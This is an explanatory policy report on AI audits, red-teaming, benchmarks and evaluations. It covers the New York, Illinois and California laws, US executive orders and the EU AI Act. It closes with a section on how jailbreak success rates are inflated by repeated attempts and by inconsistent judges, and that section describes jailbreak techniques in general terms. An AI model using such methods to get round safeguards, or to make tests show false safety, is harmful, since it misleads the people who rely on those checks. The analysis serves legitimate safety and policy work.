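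The co-authors estimate that AAL-1 would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars, AAL-2 a million or more, and the top two levels several million a year, but they describe these estimates as highly uncertain. A million dollars is only 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 500 million. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, although the proposal would also impose stricter independence rules on them.

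Conclusions at each level also go out of date. Company accounts describe a year that has ended, but Alder can change its filter the day after the auditor signs. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to specify the model version and settings each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when these change materially. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

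### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any other jurisdiction. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

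The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

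*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first systematic check on whether employers obeyed New York City's Local Law 144. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After verifying what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit report. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect other parts of the job market.

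The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that failed to, which they called "null compliance".

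Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The employers had a motive, because publishing a low ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most 1,500 dollars per violation per day, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

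Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined the published results more closely. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53 per cent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The two findings can be reconciled because the 386 ratios came from just 13 reports, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had the same small chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one such ratio.

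Missing data make the published ratios less reliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. In the example above, there might have been another 20 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

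Some audits contained little evidence about real hiring. The rules let several employers pool their data, so a company could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. The rules also permit test data when real data are too scarce, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Such an audit will almost certainly show similar results for every group, however the tool treats real people. One vendor still wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias.

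The city's rules left much of this to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence she should collect, how she should interpret it, or whether she should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Some auditors filled the gaps themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria that cover the company's governance and risk assessment as well as the required calculation. An employer could avoid the governance and risk criteria by hiring a less demanding auditor.

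Enforcement was also weak. The city department in charge relied on complaints, but candidates could rarely know whether the law covered the tool that had rejected them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies the city had reviewed and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

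Local Law 144 led employers to publish information they would not otherwise have published, and one employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. But the published audits don't show whether discrimination has fallen. The law required independent auditors and a specific calculation, but it set no standard for an acceptable result and gave auditors little guidance on evidence. Many employers could also avoid an audit by deciding that they didn't need one.

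### Illinois: an annual audit of the developer

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the annual audit as the main way the Act goes further than similar laws in California and New York.

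The Illinois law is clearer than New York City's about whom it covers. The audit duty applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year, a threshold that a company can't easily reinterpret. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

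The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly gives the same 2028 date for the duty to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the safety policy that auditors will use as their criteria. The first auditors will therefore be checking companies against frameworks that have only just become compulsory.

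The law distinguishes third-party evaluators from auditors. A developer's framework must cover its use of third-party evaluations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the developer reports the evaluators' involvement separately from the audit. If Alder were large enough for the law to apply, it would have to disclose Birch's two weeks of testing and still hire an auditor.

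The auditor's task differs from Birch's. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes an auditor who receives unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its obligations, where it has materially deviated from them, and how well its internal controls work. The auditor must also disclose who did the work and any conflicts of interest. These elements resemble those of a financial audit.

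At Alder, the auditor would have to judge whether testing the March version of Heron was a material deviation. She might decide that it was not if the later training only changed the layout of Heron's answers. But if that training greatly improved Heron's performance in biology, she should decide that it was, because readers of the system card would be relying on results for a much weaker model. Her review of internal controls might also show how the mistake happened. For example, she might find that no one at Alder is responsible for checking before a launch that the tested and released versions are the same, which Birch might never learn by attacking Heron.

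The main weakness is that developers write their own criteria. The law lists subjects that a framework must address, including the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents and the risks from using models inside the company, but a developer can address a subject without setting itself a demanding standard. If Alder removed its promise to test for biological weapons uplift and wrote that it would "consider relevant risks", its next auditor would have much less to check. Alder would at least have to publish the change, so customers and rival developers could see it.

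### California and Virginia: who may act as an auditor

California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's requirements, and they may not take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. Anyone can report misconduct, and a violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

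The law defines an auditor much more broadly than an audit. An "AI auditor" is anyone who "assesses" an AI system or model on behalf of a third party, which would include a red-teamer or a company that runs benchmarks. A covered AI audit is a check of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Birch would count as an AI auditor because it attacked Heron for two weeks, even though that work was not a covered audit. A hospital that heard "an AI auditor examined Heron" could not tell whether a covered audit had taken place.

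Lawmakers also weakened the independence rules. An earlier version barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final version forbids her only to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, and otherwise relies on the general rule about conflicting interests. She could therefore negotiate a job with Alder the week after signing a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both before and after an audit, though they accept that long ones may be impractical while so few people have the skills.

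In the signed statement, the auditor confirms only that she followed the rules for audits. The hospital has to read the rest of the report to learn what she found. The law helps by requiring the report to state its limits.

Legislators in California and Virginia have also considered giving private checkers a broader role, through bills on independent verification organisations (SB 813 and HB 797 respectively). As Brundage and colleagues describe the general idea, the government sets a level of risk that developers must stay below, and private bodies work out how to achieve and check this. This would answer the main objection to the Illinois law, because developers would no longer choose their own standard, but the government would have to be able to say how much risk is acceptable.

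### What an audit can conclude about safety

Suppose Alder's auditor signs a statement in 2028 that "Alder substantially complied with its framework". What this shows about Heron's safety depends on what the framework required. Compliance is a good sign if the framework called for thorough elicitation by an outside team and a delayed launch in the event of bad results. If it called for one benchmark, compliance shows only that Alder ran it.

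Auditing a weak test doesn't make it stronger. Alder's clean result on 1,000 harmful requests put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate for requests of that kind, and the bound stays the same if the auditor confirms every detail. But she might discover that the 1,000 requests were 40 basic ones reworded. The bound would then be roughly 1 per cent if rewordings of the same request tended only slightly to get the same result, and about 7 per cent if they always did. She might also find that Alder ran the benchmark three times and published the best result. The hospital can use her findings to decide whether to believe Alder's evidence, but it still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

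An auditor can go further if the audit criteria allow it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and to judge developers against industry best practice and applicable regulations as well as the developers' own promises. In one outcome they envisage, the auditor agrees with the company that its models currently pose low risk. This would be a judgement about safety, but it would rest on the same red-teaming, benchmarks and elicitation as the company's, and would have the same gaps.

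People tend to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap." Audits have a poor record of catching deliberate deception, and the first two AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are not meant to rule it out. Under the Illinois law, a developer determined to hide a dangerous model could probably do so if its auditor worked at AAL-1.

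### Are the standards ready?

Critics argue that it is too early to make audits compulsory. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has said that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported when the Illinois bill passed the House. Brundage and colleagues support audits but acknowledge that there is no generally accepted set of criteria for auditing advanced AI that is detailed enough to use. If auditors have to invent their own criteria, two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company could hire the more lenient one. A favourable report might then do harm by making people less careful.

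Supporters reply that auditors and standards will develop once people are required to use them. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, told The X Radio that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. Lawmakers also postponed the start date from 2027 to 2028. The history of financial auditing offers some support for the supporters' view, since accountants audited railway companies in the nineteenth century, long before the modern rules on independence existed.

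New York City's experience supports only half of this reply, because the mandate created a market but didn't produce good standards. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms as of November 2024. The firms competed for employers' business, no official body inspected their work, and a company could post an audit based on random numbers on its website alongside one based on real applicants. The market for financial audits didn't correct itself either, and Congress set up the oversight board only after Enron failed.

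A mandate is therefore more likely to work if someone also has the job of writing the criteria and checking the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body for AI, modelled on the accounting oversight board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would set the goals of an audit and update the methods often, since a detailed checklist would soon be out of date and developers would learn to satisfy it without becoming safer. They also warn that requiring more audits than competent firms can deliver encourages everyone to cut corners. Governments could begin by requiring audits of the AI they buy for health care and defence, so that auditors could practise on a smaller number of cases.

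California's register could do a small part of this job, but not before 2029. Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028. If nobody has agreed on common criteria by then, each auditor will have little to audit against beyond the client's own framework.

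## How executive orders and the EU AI Act use the words

The state audit laws deal mainly with one of the four activities. Presidents Biden and Trump and the European Union's legislators wrote rules that address several of them, often in the same sentence, so a developer's duties can depend on how its lawyers read a single word. Alder's lawyers will want to know the minimum Alder must do to comply.

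### Executive Order 14110: red-teaming without an attacker

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming in two sentences. The first describes "a structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The second adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this work, so the definition requires neither a dedicated team nor adversarial methods.

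Alder could therefore have met the definition with its benchmark of 1,000 harmful requests. The benchmark is structured, runs in a controlled environment and is designed to find flaws, although nobody chooses an attack or adapts it after a refusal. The order's examples of flaws are just as broad, ranging from discriminatory outputs to "limitations", so a test showing that Heron is bad at long division would also count. Someone who read that a company had carried out AI red-teaming, as the order defined it, could wrongly assume that skilled people had tried to break the model.

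Biden's executive order also put risk management under the loosely defined heading of red-teaming. It directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming tests "to enable deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy systems", including guidelines on "assessing and managing" the safety of the most powerful models. A red team can report faults, but managing risk also requires someone to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

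NIST also had to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", with a focus on harmful ones in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. This phrase combines three different activities: benchmarking, evaluation and auditing. A fixed test may understate a harmful capability unless testers also try to elicit it, and an auditor needs criteria to check the capability against.

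The phrase makes more sense if "benchmark" has its everyday meaning of a standard for comparison, because an auditor needs a standard. But NIST could then have complied by publishing either a set of test questions or rules of conduct for developers, which are very different documents. Another part of the order mentions "auditing and maintaining synthetic content", where "auditing" seems to mean checking pictures or text that an AI system produced.

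The most important duty required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of each model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing" and describe what they had done to improve it. "Performance" suggests a score, which red-teaming doesn't provide. Suppose Alder had reported that Heron resisted 190 of 200 attacks (95 per cent), and a rival had reported that its model resisted 40 of 50 (80 per cent). The rival may simply have hired better attackers. Alder could also have improved Heron's "performance" by teaching its filter to recognise the ten prompts that had worked.

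Until NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers. One danger was that the model would make it easier for people outside governments to develop biological weapons. Testing for this takes capability elicitation and perhaps an uplift study, so the drafters used "red-team testing" for a different activity. The word "any" also meant that a company that had done no such testing had no results to send, so an official who received an empty report could not tell whether the model was harmless or untested.

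The order defined more carefully which models the duty covered. A "dual-use foundation model" was a large, general-purpose model that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, "or could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous abilities. The definition therefore distinguished a model's abilities from what its safeguards allowed users to do, without using any of the four terms.

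Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company could therefore determine whether the duty applied without testing the model.

The order's opening principles use "evaluation" even more broadly. "Testing and evaluations" were to include monitoring after release and were meant to help ensure that systems work as intended, resist misuse, and comply with federal law. Benchmarks might help with the first aim and red-teaming with the second, while checking legal compliance is closer to an auditor's job. An agency that had done only one kind of test could still describe its work as "testing and evaluations."

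### NIST's shorter definition

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, as NOTUS reported. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in NIST's online glossary still includes the first sentence of the order's definition but omits the second. The glossary cites NIST's guidance on secure software development for AI, which the order had commissioned.

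The cut removed the references to adversarial methods and dedicated red teams, along with all the examples of flaws. The remaining sentence still mentions collaboration with developers but no longer suggests that testers act as opponents.

A glossary creates no duties, but people who write contracts borrow its definitions. Suppose a hospital requires Alder to "conduct AI red-teaming as defined by NIST". The hospital may expect two weeks of determined attacks, but Alder could rerun last year's benchmark, list the flaws it found and reasonably argue that it had met the contract.

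### The AI Act and the meanings of "evaluation"

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out "model evaluation" using "standardised protocols" and tools that reflect the state of the art. This evaluation must include adversarial testing, which developers must document. The Act thus treats red-teaming as one part of evaluation, consistent with the broad sense of "evaluation". Standardised protocols are hard to apply to red-teaming, however, because its value depends on the attackers' freedom to change their methods.

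Alder might take 500 published attack prompts, run them on every new version of Heron and file the results. The prompts would be adversarial and the procedure standardised, but nobody would have looked for a new way to make Heron fail. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, could object that Article 55 requires adversarial testing to identify systemic risks, and that old prompts identify few. Alder could reply that it had followed the protocol. The dispute would be easier to settle if the protocol standardised how a team states its threat model and judges its findings, but did not prescribe the attacks. The wording of Article 55 allows protocols that prescribe the attacks and protocols that don't.

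Article 55 of the EU AI Act treats red-teaming as part of evaluation, but Annex XI lists them separately. The annex, which sets out the technical documents developers must keep, has one entry for evaluation strategies and results and another for adversarial testing, with red-teaming as an example. A developer filling in both entries might conclude that red-teaming is separate from evaluation.

Recital 114 of the EU AI Act says that developers of models with systemic risk should do adversarial testing, as appropriate, through "internal or independent external testing". Recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties by themselves. Even if this one did, a developer could choose internal testing. The Act doesn't require an outsider to examine every model with systemic risk, and an outside tester wouldn't necessarily be an auditor.

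These duties apply only once a model has been classified as having systemic risk, and "evaluation" has another meaning at that stage. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools, including "indicators and benchmarks". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Benchmarks suit this comparison, though high capability doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous.

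The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. In the opinion article *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) describes computing power as "a screen, not a definition of risk". Its advantage is that a developer can measure it and know before training whether a model will exceed the threshold. But training methods improve. If Alder needed 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train a model this year and found a way to halve that, next year's equally capable model would take 0.8 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold.

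The European Commission can also designate a model by applying the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is "benchmarks and evaluations" of the model's capabilities, which suggests that the two are different. It covers how many tasks the model can do without more training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. Several of these matter when testers try to elicit a model's abilities, but the annex doesn't specify how hard they should try. Other criteria, such as the number of parameters or registered users, involve no testing, so a designation doesn't prove that testers found a dangerous ability.

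Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluations to investigate systemic risks, which could involve red-teaming or capability elicitation. The Office may also conduct them to check whether a developer has complied with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. Checking compliance resembles auditing, but here a regulator does it, and the Act provides for no independent auditor's opinion.

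The text describes both as evaluations of the *model*, but testing the model may be the wrong way to check compliance. Officials could send Heron questions for months without finding out that Alder had tested an earlier version, because the evidence is in Alder's logs. The Act separately lets the Commission request documents, and the AI Office may discuss internal testing with the developer before asking for access to a model. Those powers would be more useful in this case than the access to the model and its source code that Article 92 provides.

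Annex VII of the Act does use "audit" precisely. For some high-risk AI systems, an outside certification body must periodically audit the developer's quality management, give the developer an audit report and, if necessary, run further tests. The annex distinguishes examining the company from testing the system. Article 55 contains no equivalent for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

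### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of what Article 55 leaves open. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Model evaluation is the code's central term but has its weakest definition. The glossary defines it, in effect, as a way of evaluating a model during a risk assessment, without explaining what evaluating a model involves.

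The code's list of example methods is more informative. It includes question-and-answer sets, task-based tests, benchmarks, red-teaming and other adversarial testing, uplift studies and simulations. It also includes "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it, and substitute tests for subjects whose real material is classified. These methods establish very different things. If Alder announced only that it had "carried out model evaluations under the code", a hospital could not tell whether anyone had attacked Heron or measured its effect on novices.

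The code limits this freedom by requiring that a developer's methods suit the model and the risk, and that they include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. Alder's 500 old prompts would not meet these requirements, even if they satisfied a generous reading of Article 55. The drafters described the work they wanted instead of relying on the word "evaluation" to convey it.

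The code also defines elicitation, as technical work to bring out a model's abilities and tendencies systematically during a test, so that the result doesn't understate them. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation in all model evaluations. Developers must at least match the effort that the relevant attackers could make, and must test the model with tools like those it will have in use. Heron's score in the chat window would be weak evidence of what it can do as a coding agent, so Alder would need to test it with a coding agent's tools.

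The code also distinguishes internal from external validity. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method, and external validity if it holds outside the test. Counting 1,000 rewordings of 40 requests as 1,000 separate requests would weaken the internal validity of Alder's benchmark, and leaving out stage plays would weaken its external validity.

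The code goes well beyond recital 114 on outside testing. "Independent external" evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. Both they and the developer's own staff must test the model. The evaluators should have enough time and information, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse what they type, or the answers they get, without their permission. Without that rule, Alder could study Birch's attacks as they happened and patch the filter before Birch had finished.

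A developer may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the full process. The evidence for that comparison includes the new model's scores on quick benchmarks. Scores on a fixed test can therefore help a developer avoid an outside investigation that might have found problems the test can't detect.

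Outside evaluators under these rules test the model for particular risks but don't have to check whether the company followed its own safety framework, so even a thorough evaluation is not an audit of the developer. The code covers that kind of assurance in its rules on internal responsibilities, under which someone such as the head of internal audit should assure the board that the company's risk processes are adequate, with outside assurance where appropriate. The code does not require an independent audit, though readers could wrongly infer one because "independent external" and "audit" both appear in it.

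### Executive Order 14409: a secret benchmark with legal effects

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), relies on a "classified benchmarking process". Officials must use this process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. The order does not contain the words "red-teaming", "evaluation", "audit" or "test".

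A benchmark can measure a model's hacking ability, but setting the threshold requires a judgement about how much is too much. Finding the most a model could do for an attacker usually calls for capability elicitation, but the order uses the language of benchmarking. The two approaches can give very different results, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's puzzle games. If the NSA runs every model in the same plain setup, it might clear one that an attacker with better software could use to break into a bank. Adapting the setup to each model gives a better estimate of the danger but makes the scores harder to compare.

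The public doesn't know which approach the NSA takes. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments of models' offensive abilities. But when the White House announced in August that the framework was complete, it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). As with other private benchmarks, secrecy keeps the questions out of training data but also stops outsiders from checking the answers.

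Observers have used their own terms where the order leaves a gap. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with "pre-deployment evaluation". De Mooy suggests that officials could keep "classified red-teaming benchmarks" while publishing a simpler screen. Her suggestion is sensible, but the phrase combines red-teaming, which is an open-ended search, with benchmarks, which are fixed tests, and the order does not require anyone to red-team a model. A reader of these descriptions could easily think that the government benchmarks, evaluates and red-teams every advanced model.

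The order doesn't specify any test for officials to run during the 30-day period of federal access, or any result that a model must achieve. The period applies only to models already designated as covered. De Mooy expects that companies may nevertheless want to say that a model "successfully completed" a 30-day security review. A customer who heard this would probably make a similar mistake and think that the model had passed a test.

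A model that falls below the threshold has not passed a general safety test. The Congressional Research Service confirms that coverage depends on cyber capabilities. Heron might be mediocre at hacking but excellent at explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the benchmark would not show the second ability. The process also assesses what a model can do, so it won't necessarily show whether the filter on Alder's chat assistant works.

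Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the label isn't voluntary, because the NSA assigns it using a benchmark that developers "can't see or contest", as quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The text supports him, since officials share their assessments only "as appropriate" and the order provides no appeal. His objection is strongest for models already on sale, which the agency can test as any other customer could. The agency would normally need the developer to hand over an unreleased model before it could benchmark it.

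### What has happened since June

The government was restricting models before the framework was ready. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The think tank argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. No published benchmark result or threshold let outsiders judge either decision.

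In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had directed the government's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. If the reports are right, the public lost this source of test results just as a secret benchmark was introduced.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to an official whom Stanciuc cites, and then began talks on the next steps. It also told major developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational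 or that any company had begun supplying models through it.

"Access" is ambiguous too. Defense One explains that it could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a copy for security testing. The NSA is already trying out a version of Mythos for its own work, so news that the agency has access to a model doesn't show that it has benchmarked the model.

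*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the programme, and the campaign group Protect Democracy criticised how little they had revealed about their tests. At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord brings auditing back into federal policy. It concerns how the companies run themselves, which a hacking benchmark cannot measure.

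In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed bringing outsiders into the classified process. Federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, would assess the government's standards as third parties, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres could catch a badly designed benchmark, but they would be checking the government's test, not the developers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still not public as of 13 October.

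### The wording compared

The table pairs the main phrases in these texts with the activities they cover. The last column lists requirements that a reader might assume but the wording doesn't include.

| Text | Word used | Activity meant | Activity left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, definition | "AI red-teaming" | Any structured search for flaws, including a fixed test | Attacks by an adversary |
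| Order 14110, task for NIST | "Benchmarks for evaluating and auditing" | Probably tests of dangerous capabilities | An audit of a developer against criteria |
| Order 14110, reporting duty | "Performance" in red-team testing | Reports of failures, together with tests of dangerous capabilities | A minimum level of elicitation |
| NIST glossary | "Artificial intelligence red-teaming" | Any structured search for flaws | Adversarial methods, even as the usual practice |
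| AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | "Benchmarks" and "evaluations" | Comparing capabilities to classify a model | Red-teaming; thorough elicitation |
| AI Act, Article 55 and recital 114 | "Model evaluation" | Standardised tests and adversarial testing | Compulsory outside testing; an audit |
| AI Act, Article 92 | "Evaluations" | Official tests for risk and checks on compliance | An independent auditor's signed conclusion |
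| Code of practice | "Model evaluation" | Any suitable method, with elicitation and open-ended testing | An independent audit of the developer |
| Order 14409 | "Classified benchmarking process" | Measuring hacking ability against a danger threshold | Red-teaming of safeguards; tests for biological weapons; an audit |

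## Wrong conclusions when one kind of test stands in for another

Suppose Alder announces that Heron "passed independent red-teaming", meaning that Birch attacked the chat assistant for two weeks and Alder fixed the faults. The announcement is accurate, but a hospital might conclude from it that Heron is safer than a rival model, that an auditor has approved Alder's safety work, or that Heron couldn't help anyone make a poison. The announcement alone doesn't establish any of these. Asking a specialist may not help, because specialists also disagree about the terms. Elliot Jones, whose team had interviewed developers and independent assessors, told Lawfare that some of them considered audits a kind of evaluation, while others considered evaluation part of an audit.

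### A red-team result read as a score

Alder's red team gets Heron to give harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests, and a rival developer's team gets its own model to give them to 20 of 100. These results show that Heron is the safer model only if the two teams made similar requests and the same number of attempts, defined success the same way, and judged it equally accurately.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, published in January 2026 by six Microsoft employees, sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of two attack success rates sound. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it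 is supposed to estimate. To meet both conditions, a red team has to specify the population of harmful requests it samples from, what counts as a success, and what resources the attacker has.

The name "attack success rate" is misleading because the figure is usually the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If one of 50 attempts to get instructions for a phishing website succeeds, many researchers would record that goal as achieved. A team can therefore raise its rate by making more attempts at each goal.

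The Microsoft researchers found this problem in a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested both on Meta's Llama 2 model. Their own technique, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, succeeded on 89 per cent of requests. An established technique, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, succeeded on 31 per cent. But they generated only one answer per request with the established technique, after 500 rounds of search, and 392 with their own (eight under each of 49 settings), from which another model picked the most promising. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98 per cent. The gap between 89 and 31 per cent therefore doesn't show which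 technique is better.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on two versions of Llama 2, generating 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent except under the most random settings. The success rate for the best of 49 answers rose as the settings became more random, because more requests then had a small chance of success.

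Repetition may also explain much of the apparent success of more elaborate jailbreaks. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 of them on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, and compared the results with asking once without a jailbreak. When the Microsoft researchers later asked one of these models 50 times without a jailbreak, they succeeded on 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak had succeeded on 88 per cent with that model, and most of the others on less than 60 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

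Some of the "harmful" requests in that study were also harmless. One asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, the Microsoft researchers thought one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that rightly answered the acceptable requests would have a higher attack success rate and so would look less safe.

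Errors in judging can also make equally safe models appear to differ. Let a be the true attack success rate, T the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and F the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then Ta + F(1 − a). Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the same judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. If T is 0.9 and F is 0.3 for one model, its reported rate will average 60 per cent. If T is 0.76 and F is 0.16 for the other, its reported rate will average 46 per cent, which is 14 points lower.

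In one published case, the choice of judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to a jailbreak. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak's success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

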